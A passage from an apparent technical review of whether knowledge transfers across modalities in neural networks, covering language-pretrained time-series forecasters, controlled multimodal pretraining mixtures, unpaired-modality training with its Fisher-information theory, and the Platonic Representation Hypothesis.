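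| Exchange rates | 0.553 | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.129 |

The frozen language model now clearly beats a backbone that does almost nothing. The comparison lacks a frozen GPT-2 with random weights, so it does not prove that training on text was responsible. A backbone trained on time series did better than the frozen language model on five of the seven datasets. Starting that training from language weights made little difference, as the two right-hand columns never differ by more than about 3%.

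Zhang and colleagues also found that a backbone starting from random weights needed between 15 and 50 million time-series samples to match the frozen language weights, depending on the test set. They call this a small amount, and it is small compared with modern pretraining collections, but a hospital or shop with a few thousand readings will never have that much. Such a user could instead download a forecaster already pretrained on time series. The three that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same 100 million samples beat the frozen language model on most of the test sets.

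### Eight billion observations and seven unseen data sets

Qiu and colleagues made the strongest case for the language model. They trained forecasters on 55 data sets at once and held out seven others, with more than 8 billion observations in all. Each system received 512 past readings in 16 patches, together with a written prompt, and forecast between 96 and 720 steps ahead. They compared pretrained GPT-2, GPT-2 with random weights, and no GPT-2 in two set-ups. In the first, GPT-2 was frozen and the systems used mixtures of word vectors, much as Time-LLM does. In the second, GPT-2 was trained along with everything else.

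In the frozen group, pretrained weights had a lower mean squared error than random ones on all 17 test sets, ten of them held-out portions of the training collection and seven entirely new. But the frozen random backbone had a higher absolute error than no backbone on all 17, so beating it is little evidence for using a language model.

The useful comparison is between the system with pretrained GPT-2 and the system without GPT-2. The version with GPT-2 did better on 12 of 17 datasets by either measure. It cut squared error by an average of about 2% on the ten familiar datasets and 18% on the seven unseen ones.

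| Unseen data | Frozen, pretrained | Frozen, random | Frozen group, no GPT-2 | Trained, pretrained | Trained, random | Trained group, no GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 | 1.564 |
| Solar power | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.311 |
| Air quality | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| Plant sap flow (CzenLan) | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.337 |
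| Plant sap flow (ZafNoo) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| NASDAQ shares | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 | 0.749 | 0.793 | 1.023 |
| Road traffic (PEMS) | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.281 |

The largest gain by far was on NASDAQ shares, where the frozen pretrained model cut the error by 60%, from 1.854 to 0.735. Without that dataset, the average gain on unseen data falls from 18% to 11%.

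The NASDAQ figure deserves caution for two reasons. First, the dataset has only five series of 1,244 steps each. Forecasting 720 steps from 512 past readings takes 1,232 steps, so each series offers at most 13 test windows, which overlap almost completely. Second, the baseline was weak. Both groups include a system without GPT-2, which scored 1.854 on NASDAQ in one group and 1.023 in the other. The gain is 28% against the better of these and 7% against GPT-2 trained from random weights, which scored 0.793.

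The wind and solar results are more robust. If we compare the best pretrained system for each data set with the best of the four systems without pretraining, the pretrained one still does better on 12 of the 17 sets, with gains of 27% on wind and 21% on solar.

On the five data sets where removing the language model gave better forecasts, error was 2% to 8% higher with the frozen pretrained model. Tan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also used four of these sets (ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity). On those four, the two sides agree that forecasts are more accurate without the language model.

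Qiu and colleagues attribute the pattern to "shifting", a measure of how far the distribution of values changes over time. The six familiar datasets with high shifting are the same six on which keeping the pretrained weights beat removing the language model. Because they found this link after seeing the results, they also generated artificial series in which only the shifting varied, and the pretrained model's advantage again grew as shifting increased.

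They then added a small trained component that sent each token either through GPT-2 or around it. On the unseen data sets, about 73% of tokens went through GPT-2 when it was pretrained and frozen, but only about 20% did when it was frozen with random weights. This difference supports the error figures but is not an independent test, because the component learned from the same forecasting errors. The share of tokens sent through GPT-2 is also not a reliable guide to which route is better. On ZafNoo, the component sent 78% of tokens through the pretrained model, although the system without GPT-2 had the lower error.

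The written prompt complicates all these comparisons. It names the data set, describes its variables and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the past readings. Presumably neither a system without a language model nor one with frozen random weights can read it. Removing the prompts made the pretrained forecasts noticeably worse, especially on unseen data. Some of the gain on such data may therefore come from the language model's ability to read English, which would not show that its knowledge transfers to numbers.

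Qiu and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues on word-vector mixtures. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the frozen systems, which used the mixtures, beat the trained ones more than 90% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added Time-LLM's mixing step to their frozen GPT-2, errors rose on all seven data sets, including from 0.263 to 0.896 on Electricity. The two designs differ in how they summarise the word table and in whether the model also receives a prompt. Neither study shows which difference matters.

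### A faster start

Roger and colleagues asked how quickly a language-trained network learns to forecast, and why. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 152 collections of time series and compared it with the same network trained in full from random weights. They express effective data transfer, $D_T$, as a multiple of training steps.

The table also gives errors after 128 training steps, when the gap was large. These errors are measured with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual value. Lower scores are better. In these columns, training changed only some parts of the random network, the same parts as in the pretrained one.

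| What trains | $D_T$ | Next value, pretrained | Next value, random | 64 steps ahead, pretrained | 64 steps ahead, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.8 | 49.5 | 151.8 | 119.0 | 168.9 |
| LoRA in the attention layers | 5.2 | 20.1 | 154.5 | 137.2 | 171.4 |
| LoRA plus input and output layers | 3.4 | 22.5 | 50.7 | 138.8 | 137.9 |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3 | 59.6 | 111.6 | 141.5 | 141.3 |

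Even with a frozen backbone, the pretrained network reached its target error in fewer than half the steps needed by a randomly initialised network with all its weights trained. Pretraining helps most when the whole network is trained, so the language weights are more useful as a starting point than as a fixed component.

The advantage of pretraining is less consistent for longer forecasts. At 64 steps ahead, the pretrained and random networks tied in two of the four settings. None of the networks forecast well yet. ARIMA beat every entry in the table, scoring 11.9 on the next value and 116.6 at 64 steps.

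To explain the speed, Roger and colleagues measured whether different series push the weights in the same direction. For each of 32 held-out series they computed the gradient $g_i$, which gives the direction of weight change that would most increase the error on that series, and then averaged the similarity over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

A value near 1 means an adjustment that helps one series also helps the others. A value near 0 means the adjustments are unrelated and partly cancel when averaged over a batch. The pretrained network had high agreement from the first step, and its error began to fall immediately. The random network's agreement stayed near zero until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, and its error began to fall only then.

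The timing is good evidence that gradient agreement and fast learning occur together. It does not show that knowledge of sequences produced the agreement, since well-scaled starting weights might also produce it.

### Reading curves out of text

Roger and colleagues also looked for time-series structure in the language model before any fine-tuning. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each through the frozen Qwen3-0.6B. At every token they joined the vectors from all 28 layers into one list of 28,672 numbers, and a single linear layer turned that list into one number, so each passage became a curve of 512 points.

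No passage has a correct curve, so the researchers trained the linear layer by matching passages' curves to real time series. At each step they compared a passage's curve with 128 candidates from a bank of 10,000 series and adjusted the layer to bring the curve nearer to the closest one. They added a penalty to keep the curves from all having the same mix of frequencies.

The finished curves matched 686 different real series. The average squared difference between a curve and its nearest real series was 0.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about two-thirds. (Both have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the squared difference equals $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation.) On 1,000 new passages, the difference rose only to 0.72. Picking the best of 10,000 candidates inevitably produces some resemblance, so these figures need to be compared with the controls.

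Roger and colleagues tested pretrained and random weights, each with real text and with random tokens. With pretrained weights and random tokens, the curves matched only four different series. With random weights and real text, they matched 54. Only trained weights and meaningful text together gave varied, realistic curves. An appendix seems inconsistent with the count of 54, because it compares the best 200 distinct matches of the random-weights network. Pretrained weights did better in both places. Over the best 54 matches, the average difference was 0.350 with pretrained weights and 0.721 with random ones.

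They then used the curves to forecast 500 real series. For each series, they found the text-derived curve that best fitted the first 256 readings and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, against 2.27 for repeating the last reading. But the curves had the lower error on only 37% of the series. On those, their error was typically a quarter of the other method's or less, because repeating the last reading fails badly when a series jumps or drifts, and a few such failures dominate the average.

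Repeating one value for 256 steps is also an easy rule to beat. It would be more informative to retrieve curves made by the random-weights network, or to take the forecast from the closest real series in the bank. The probe shows that the vectors inside a language model change in an orderly way as it reads text, and that a linear layer can turn those changes into plausible curves. But the forecasting result is too weak to show that this structure contains much information about how real series continue.

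### Whether random weights catch up

In Roger and colleagues' experiments, language pretraining sped up learning but did not make the final forecasts more accurate. After 4,096 steps, or about 524,000 training windows, the pretrained and randomly initialised networks had similar errors in all four settings, at both forecast lengths. Their responses to simple test waves had also become similar, scoring between 0.855 and 0.988 on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of vectors.

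Riachi and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier, and three researchers worked on both studies. The earlier study used T5, an older language model, in sizes of 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, and fed in the numbers in three ways. In every case the randomly initialised network stopped improving, while the pretrained one was still improving when training ended, so the final size of the gap is unknown.

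The studies differ in model, training data and training objective, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that models started from random weights and from language-trained weights were within 3% of each other after 100 million samples, which is closer to Roger and colleagues' result. The benefit of language weights probably fades with enough time-series data, at least for GPT-2 and Qwen3, though T5 may be an exception.

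Better language models mostly don't make better forecasters, which suggests that skill with language isn't what helps. Riachi and colleagues tried Flan-T5, a version of T5 that was further trained to follow instructions and does better on language tasks. It forecast worse than random weights for the first 6 million time-series tokens and stayed behind plain T5 throughout. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with frozen models of 1.8 and 8 billion parameters and got slightly higher errors on most data sets. Qiu and colleagues saw no consistent gain from a stronger model. Larger versions of T5 did forecast better when time-series data were scarce, but that advantage tapered off with more training.

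In Lu and colleagues' 2021 tests, random weights matched in scale to the pretrained ones accounted for much of the apparent gain from pretraining. None of these forecasting studies reports that control, so better-scaled starting weights could still explain much of the faster start that Roger and colleagues measured.

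## Training on several modalities at once, with the mixture controlled

The forecasting systems learned from text first and from numbers later. Another way to test for transfer is to train one network from random weights on several modalities together, repeat the run with one ingredient changed, and compare the results. The main reason to start from random weights, given in *Beyond Language Modeling*, is that a pretrained language model already has knowledge, so it is hard to tell what it learned from the mixture.

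*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August 2026 study led from Meta, reports the most detailed series of such experiments. Its standard network has 2.3 billion weights. It continues text, describes images or answers questions about them (understanding), and produces images by removing noise (generation). Text and image tokens share the attention layers, but each kind has its own feedforward layers. Images first pass through SigLIP-2, a frozen encoder that other researchers had trained on images paired with text. Every run used the same random seed.

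### Adding text to a fixed amount of image data

The researchers first fixed the image data at 50 billion tokens and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each network on questions about images and tested it on 16 benchmarks in four groups. Scores rose with more text in all four groups, most steeply on questions that need outside knowledge and questions about charts and printed words. With more text, the networks also generated images that matched their prompts better, and they removed noise from images more accurately, even without a prompt.

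This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Total training grew from 50 to 250 billion tokens, and no run used the extra 200 billion on images. The benchmark questions are in English, so a network that has seen no ordinary text has a disadvantage unrelated to vision. SigLIP-2 also learned from text, so even the network with no added text received image representations shaped by language.

The researchers answered the last objection by repeating the experiment with raw pixels, which a small new input layer turned into tokens. Text still improved both understanding and generation. But the repeated experiments mostly tested generation from a prompt, so they provide little evidence about unprompted generation, where a better grasp of English would be least able to explain a benefit from text.

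A second set of runs controlled for the growth in total training by giving every network one trillion tokens and varying only each modality's share. The image tokens were split evenly between understanding and generation.

| Text share | Text tokens (billions) | Image tokens (billions) | Perplexity on text (lower is better) | Visual questions, average score | Prompt-following in generated images (GenEval) |
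|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 19.27 | 32.7 | 0.148 |
| 30% | 300 | 700 | 16.73 | 35.0 | 0.183 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 15.98 | 37.0 | 0.219 |
| 70% | 700 | 300 | 15.68 | 38.1 | 0.219 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.204 |

The network with 100 billion image tokens answered more visual questions correctly than the one with 900 billion. Better English must account for some of this, but scores also rose from 42.9 to 46.3 on the benchmarks built around counting and spatial layout, while falling from 22.9 to 21.4 on reading words and charts in pictures. The noise-removal error showed no trend across the nine text shares, staying between 0.280 and 0.300. In these runs, text helped the network answer questions about pictures and follow prompts, but there was no sign that it made the network better at modelling the pictures themselves.

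The visual average also fell and then rose as the share of text increased, from 36.1 with 20% text to 35.0 with 30% and 36.8 with 40%, so differences of about a point between single runs mean little.

### Adding images to a fixed amount of text

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The researchers held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data. Language benchmark scores and perplexity both got slightly worse. Adding image-generation data instead made no consistent difference.

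They blame the small loss on captions, which are an unusual kind of text. *Beyond Language Modeling* has better evidence for this, from networks trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion of other data. Adding video without any text gave the best perplexity of the mixtures, slightly better than text alone on held-out web pages. Adding captioned web images gave the worst. The researchers also measured the cosine distance between ordinary web text and three sets of captions. Captions that a model had rewritten were furthest away, at 0.286, against 0.196 for the original web captions, and they hurt language performance more. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

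The two studies got different results for video, which worsened text perplexity by 0.052 in the later one. That study used a tenth as much text and a different video collection, and both effects are small. Neither study found that training on pictures or video did much to improve a network's language.

### Why plain colours helped more than photographs

The result that most complicates claims of knowledge transfer comes from an experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* that varied the complexity of the images, from single-colour squares to natural photographs. Each network trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion image tokens, and most of the images had no captions.

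Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text it has not seen. If the network gives probability $p_i$ to the word piece that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the network's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely pieces of text. The table shows how adding each kind of image to the training data changed perplexity compared with training on the same text alone.

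| Images trained alongside the text | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain single-colour squares | −0.211 (better) |
| Random noise | −0.183 (better) |
| Video frames | +0.052 (worse) |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 (worse) |

Blue squares and random noise contain no information about words or the world. Photographs show many of the objects that web text describes, yet they made prediction slightly worse. If knowledge were passing from images to text, photographs should have done better than squares or noise. Under Chang and colleagues' definition of "universal knowledge", a plain square would contain more of it than a photograph.

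The gain is small. Judging by the runs in the earlier table, the networks trained on 50 billion text tokens probably had a perplexity of around 20, so an improvement of 0.2 is about 1%, or 0.01 in the training loss. By comparison, going from 100 to 200 billion text tokens lowered perplexity by 1.76 in the trillion-token runs.

With only one seed, the effect could be noise. The trillion-token runs give a rough estimate of how large that noise is. Nine of them had the same 500 billion tokens of text but divided the image tokens differently between understanding and generation, and their perplexities all fell between 15.98 and 16.06. A gain of 0.2 is much larger than that spread. The losses from video and photographs are within it, so "no effect" describes them about as well as "harm" does. Runs with less text may vary more.

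Plain squares also improved perplexity, by 0.266, when the network used raw pixels instead of SigLIP-2, so SigLIP-2's training on text cannot be the cause of the gain. When the network used SigLIP-2 only for understanding images and a separate image compressor for generating them, the gain shrank to 0.024, which could be chance.

In another control, the researchers had the network process the images but counted the image error as zero, so it learned nothing from them. Its results closely matched those of the text-only network. The benefit must therefore come from the weight adjustments that the image task causes, rather than from simply having images in the input.

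Optimisation seems a more likely cause than regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Regularisation usually helps when data are scarce, and 50 billion tokens is a lot of text for a network of this size. The training method, AdamW, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a second task changes how fast the shared weights move, whatever the task is about. An easy task might also push the attention layers into a generally useful state early in training. In that state they might copy from earlier tokens, since every patch of a plain square is alike, but noise does not reward copying and it helped nearly as much.

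Nobody has tested these explanations directly. An easy first test would be to retune the learning rate for the text-only network. If that recovered the 0.2, it would mean the images had only been compensating for a poor learning rate.

The reverse experiment, which kept the photographs and varied the text, gave a similar pattern. The text ranged from words made of one repeated letter, through random strings of letters, to real web pages. Every kind of text lowered the noise-removal error compared with training on images alone, and the repeated letters lowered it most, by 0.0153 with a prompt and 0.0168 without. The trillion-token runs differed by about that much for no apparent reason, so this half of the result is less certain.

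### Which layers the modalities share

The same plain squares can help or harm, depending on the architecture. The researchers trained on the 100-billion-token mixture again, using the simplest data for both text and images, and varied which parts of the network the two modalities shared. This table shows changes relative to networks trained on one modality, with negative numbers indicating improvements.

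| Parts with separate copies for text and images | Text perplexity | Noise-removal error on images |
|---|---|---|
| None (everything shared) | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feedforward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feedforward and attention layers | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feedforward, attention and final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

When the two modalities shared the whole network, training on each worsened performance on the other. Giving each its own feedforward layers made them improve each other's performance instead. Separating the attention layers as well removed most of this gain, and separate final normalisation also reduced it. The last row is reassuring, because two networks that share almost nothing should behave like two networks trained separately.

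The researchers suggest that feedforward layers learn what is specific to each modality, while shared attention lets the modalities provide context for each other. The first claim fits the data well, but the second is harder to reconcile with their choice of images, because a plain square provides no context for a sentence.

Separate layers also add weights. The version with two sets of feedforward layers has 2.3 billion weights and the fully shared one has 1.5 billion, although each token passes through the same number of weights in both. *Beyond Language Modeling* made the same comparison on real data and found that separate feedforward layers improved text perplexity, image generation and visual question answering. Pangaea shares all its blocks, so by this evidence it had the less favourable design.

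*Omni-C* gives a sense of how much accuracy is lost when three modalities fully share one encoder. It compares a shared encoder, trained on about 1.28 million samples of each modality, with three encoders of the same size, each trained on one modality. It reports average accuracies over 9 image, 4 audio and 4 text tasks.

| Test | Images, separate | Images, shared | Audio, separate | Audio, shared | Text, separate | Text, shared |
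|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4 | 35.7 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 42.7 | 34.7 |
| Linear probe | 64.7 | 63.6 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuning part of the backbone | 84.1 | 82.1 | 61.1 | 58.1 | 84.3 | 81.7 |

The shared encoder does worse than the separate networks in seven of the nine comparisons. Most of its 8-point loss on text comes from one task, sorting news stories by topic, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 56.1%. After fine-tuning, it trails by 2 to 3 points on every modality, a modest loss for replacing three networks with one. The shared encoder saw three times as many samples in total, so it should have come out ahead if training on one modality helped much with the others.

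Training on several modalities clearly helped only in the linear probe on audio. A version trained on just images and audio did better still, scoring 36.2% against 33.1% for the audio encoder, with the largest gain on recognising musical instruments. This agrees with Pangaea's gains on spectrograms. After fine-tuning, the image-and-audio version lost its advantage, scoring 57.9% against the audio encoder's 61.1%.

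### Training together or in turn

Most of the transfer experiments in earlier sections trained on one modality and then moved to another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared this sequential approach with joint training. The researchers split a trillion tokens 50/25/25 between text, understanding and generation, and tried all six orders of training on one task at a time. Joint training beat every order on the visual tests. Mixing 12.5% of the earlier data back into the later stages, to limit forgetting, closed only a little of the gap.

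They also delayed the images, training networks on up to 800 billion tokens of text first. Visual scores fell steadily as the delay grew, an effect they call "vision laziness". But every run used a trillion tokens in total, and images made up half of the tokens left after the text-only phase. The network that started with images therefore got 500 billion image tokens, while the one that waited longest got 100 billion. Less training on images could explain much of the decline.

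A larger comparison avoids this problem. The researchers trained two networks of 13.5 billion weights on two trillion tokens each, with the same number of image tokens, but one network saw no images until 60% of training was over. The network that saw images earlier scored 41.4 on visual questions and 52.9 on language benchmarks, compared with 40.7 and 51.8 for the other, which did marginally better on one test of generated images. Joint training still looks better, but only by about a point.

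*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that "early fusion" and "late fusion" models performed about equally when both were trained from scratch. This doesn't contradict the Meta result, because the terms mean different things in the two studies. In the 2025 work, a late-fusion model has a separate image encoder and trains on images from the beginning. The finding suggests that a network can use images and text well without sharing every layer between them.

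### Removing a concept from one task

All the experiments so far compare overall scores, which cannot show which concepts transferred. To trace single concepts, the Meta researchers built about a million artificial scenes, each containing one to seven simple objects. Each scene came with captions, questions and answers, and an image for the network to generate. Because a program placed every object, the researchers could, for example, delete every mention of yellow from one task and leave the other unchanged.

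Suppose the network never generates a yellow object in training but does answer questions about yellow objects. If the concept transfers, the network should produce a yellow cube on request more often than a control network that saw no yellow in either task. The researchers tested this for colour, shape, position, size and number, from question answering to generation and from generation to question answering.

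Colour and shape did not transfer in either direction. A network that could recognise yellow was no better than the control at drawing it, and one that could draw yellow could not name it. Position, size and number transferred from understanding to generation, though the network still did worse than one trained on them in both tasks. Only number transferred from generation to understanding, and only slightly.

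A network can fail an immediate test and still have learned something useful. When the researchers trained the networks for 2,000 more steps with the missing colour or shape restored, those that had earlier drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control. Their accuracy, averaged over the recovery period, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Earlier practice at recognising a colour did not similarly help networks learn to draw it, and practice at recognising a shape helped only marginally.

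The scenes are a clean test of transfer between tasks, but they don't test transfer to an unseen modality, because both tasks use the same images with matching text. Each concept also had only 100 test questions or prompts, which leaves a standard error of up to 5 points. The vision-language model that judged the generated images had also written the captions.

### Shared weights and shared labels

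Gupta and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with data that are closer to unpaired. Their method alternately passes two modalities through one shared network, then keeps only the part used for the target modality. They also prove that, for linear models, unpaired data can improve estimates of what the modalities share.

In the first set of experiments, a small shared transformer learned to predict the next piece of an image or other input in some batches and the next piece of text in others. A linear probe then measured what the network had learned about the target modality. All scores are averages of three runs.

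| Data set | Task | Target modality only | With unpaired second modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | sarcasm in television clips | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| MIMIC | diagnoses from hospital records | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| MOSI | sentiment in video | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| MOSEI | sentiment in video | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| UR-FUNNY | humour in talks | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Oxford Pets | breeds of cat and dog | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 79.9 | 81.0 |
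| DTD | textures | 78.1 | 78.5 |

The gain averages 1.5 points and is positive on all eight. The joint version had one more setting to tune than the baseline, the number of steps before the second modality joined. This setting had four options, and a wider search tends to find a slightly better score. MUStARD has only 690 clips, so its 3.6-point gain may come from a few test clips. On MIMIC, the network trained on raw measurements rather than features extracted beforehand.

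The data are unpaired only in the order they are presented. In MUStARD, the words and pictures come from the same clips, and shuffling them hides which belong together without changing their subject matter.

The supervised experiments link the modalities more strongly. Gupta and colleagues trained one classifier on the outputs of a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and a frozen language model. The texts were sentences about the classes, such as a description of the Sphynx as a hairless cat, and each was labelled with its class. Photographs and sentences labelled "Sphynx" therefore adjust the same row of the classifier. The sentences are matched to classes of photographs rather than to individual photographs.

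They also tried initialising the classifier with each class's average text vector. The next table shows results for the two steps separately, averaged over ten image data sets with a frozen encoder.

| Labelled images per class | Images only | Joint training with text | Joint training, classifier started from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| 16 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.4 |

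With one image per class, the gain is 5.9 points, about half from the better starting point and half from joint training. With 16 images per class, the gain falls to 1.5 points. The gain is also smaller with a stronger image encoder. When the researchers fine-tuned the image encoder as well, joint training added 2.0 points to the small DINOv2 and 0.9 to the next size up.

### How many words an image is worth

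To put a price on each modality, Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy with different numbers of images and texts per class and fitted a plane to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,n_{\text{image}} + c\,n_{\text{text}}$$

One more image then raises accuracy as much as $b/c$ more texts, which the researchers convert to a number of words. On the Oxford Pets photographs, one image equalled about 1,034 words. With the same encoders on other data sets, the figure reached 3,220, for aircraft models. With CLIP's encoders, which paired training had already aligned, it fell to 228 on Oxford Pets.

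Gupta and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first few texts, whereas a plane implies that each text helps equally. The rate is therefore an average over the range they tested. It applies to sentences that describe the classes in the test, so it doesn't measure the value of ordinary prose.

They also tested whether replacing half the target data with another modality could ever help, using synthetic data in which two modalities reflected the same ten hidden numbers. Training on 5,000 samples of each modality worked better than training on 10,000 samples of the target alone. But they had cut nine of the ten numbers to a twentieth of their strength in the target's training samples and restored them in its test samples, so the second modality supplied the information they had removed. Real data may have such gaps, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

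### Three modalities, and text about the wrong subject

Adding a third modality gave larger gains on a benchmark that links images to sounds. Its classes were matched by hand, with barking paired with dog breeds, for example. Accuracy is measured on 19 classes of sound.

| Training data | 1 sound per class | 2 sounds | 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 28.8 | 39.9 | 52.2 |
| Audio and images | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
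| Audio and text | 35.5 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| All three | 44.5 | 51.5 | 56.6 |

Adding modalities mostly improved performance, but not every time, as Gupta and colleagues say it does. Adding images made the four-sound result worse, and with two sounds per class the full mixture did slightly worse than audio and text. The audio encoder came from AudioCLIP, whose sound vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's image and text vectors. Paired training had therefore connected the three modalities before this experiment, and the hand-matched labels connected them again.

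In the most informative control, the researchers replaced the helpful text with irrelevant text. They trained a classifier on photographs of 397 kinds of scene, such as airports and kitchens, alongside sentences about car models.

| Labelled images per class | Images only | With text about cars | With text about the scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2 | 35.3 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
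| 16 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 |

Adding text about cars did not improve the score, except possibly by one point with a single image per class. The right-hand column slightly overstates the benefit of the related text, because its figures match those of the version whose classifier started from text averages. Joint training without that start scored 37.3 with one image per class, only 2 points above training with the irrelevant text.

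In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, whether the second modality helped depended on its subject, whereas in the Meta experiments language benefited from plain squares and noise but not from photographs. The two set-ups left different things to learn. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on top of encoders that were already good, so the text could add little except information about the classes. The Meta networks started from random weights, so almost anything that changed how their shared layers trained could affect the score.

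## Why transfer could happen: theory and comparisons of representations

No single account of transfer easily explains both why only related text helped a classifier and why plain squares helped a language model. Three are in competition:

- **Shared causes.** Pictures, words and sounds come from one world, so data in one modality can help a network learn about things that also appear in another. The gain should depend on subject matter and vanish when the subjects have nothing in common.
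- **Converging representations.** Networks that become good enough, on whatever modality, end up arranging things in the same way. The arrangements should look more alike as networks improve, and transfer should become easier.
- **Easier optimisation.** Pretrained weights have a scale and structure that suit further training. The subject of the pretraining data should hardly matter, and random weights with the right statistics should do nearly as well.

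More than one can be true at once, so experiments have to measure how much each contributes.

### How information from two modalities adds up

The theorems in Gupta and colleagues' paper make the shared-causes account precise for a simple case. They describe each sample as a weighted sum of hidden quantities plus noise:

$$X_i = A_i\,\theta_c + A'_i\,\theta_x + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_j = B_j\,\theta_c + B'_j\,\theta_y + \text{noise}$$

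Here $\theta_c$ contains the quantities that affect both modalities, while $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ each affect only one. For photographs and descriptions of dogs, $\theta_c$ might include the breed's size, $\theta_x$ the lighting, and $\theta_y$ the writer's style. The matrices $A$ and $B$ give how strongly each sample reflects each quantity.

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a quantity. For a single quantity, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the information. Information from independent samples adds up, whichever modality they come from, so photographs don't have to be paired with matching descriptions.

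Suppose each sample of X carries 0.01 units of information about one shared quantity, and each sample of Y carries 0.03.

| Data | Information | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples of X | 1 | 1 |
| 200 samples of X | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 of X and 100 of Y | 4 | 0.25 |
| 100 of X and 100 of a Y that shares nothing with it | 1 | 1 |

In this example, 100 samples of Y improve the estimate for X more than another 100 samples of X would. When the modalities share no quantity, the gain is exactly zero, however much of Y there is. The gain also shrinks as target data accumulate. With 10,000 samples of X, the information is 100, and adding 100 samples of Y cuts the variance by only about 3%.

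Gupta and colleagues prove more general versions of this for many shared quantities. Adding Y improves the estimates of only those shared quantities that a sample of Y reflects. If X carries no information about one of these quantities, no amount of X makes it possible to estimate that quantity, but a little Y does.

That last result is often of limited use, because knowing a quantity that never affects X doesn't help predict X. Such knowledge matters only if later samples of X depend on something the training samples did not show, and Gupta and colleagues built this situation into their synthetic experiment.

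The proof also has a gap because it computes the variance from the information about the shared quantities alone and leaves out their overlap with the quantities specific to one modality. Suppose every sample of Y measures the shared quantity plus a fixed, unknown offset specific to Y. Y then depends on the shared quantity, as the theorem requires, but its samples can't separate that quantity from the offset, so Y adds no information about it and the variance stays at 1. The result holds if the contributions of the shared and modality-specific quantities vary separately from sample to sample.

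This model is even further from a neural network. The theorems assume that the learner already knows $A$ and $B$, which describe how pictures and words each reflect the world. A network has to learn this, which is the hard part when it has no paired examples. The theorems also assume that the model is correct, in which case extra data can never hurt. Real networks do suffer negative transfer, as when the Meta researchers made text and images share every layer. Gupta and colleagues describe the accumulation of training gradients on shared weights as a practical analogue of adding information, but they do not prove that the analogy holds.

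Their experiments still fit the theory's main predictions, with the largest gains where images were few and almost none from irrelevant text. In the network they had trained on shuffled television clips, several neurons' responses to a clip's pictures and to its words were more strongly correlated than those of any neuron in an untrained network, and the correlation grew during training. For most neurons it was weaker on sarcastic clips, where words and expressions conflict. Since the words and pictures came from the same clips, this supports the idea that the network learned from shared subject matter, but it isn't evidence about unrelated data.

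### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make the stronger claim that networks trained on different modalities are converging on the same representation. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea that people perceive shadows of an ideal reality. They argue that three things push networks towards the same representation: larger networks can fit more of the possible solutions, training on more tasks rules out more of those solutions, and training tends to favour simple ones.

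They derive the result for an idealised world and a method called contrastive learning, which rewards a network for giving similar vectors to items that occur near each other. Up to a constant, the dot product of two items' vectors then approaches

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If two events each make up 10% of observations and the pair occurs 5% of the time, the ratio is 5 and $K$ is about 1.6. A camera and a writer who recorded the same events would find the same frequencies, so a network trained on either record would learn the same similarities.

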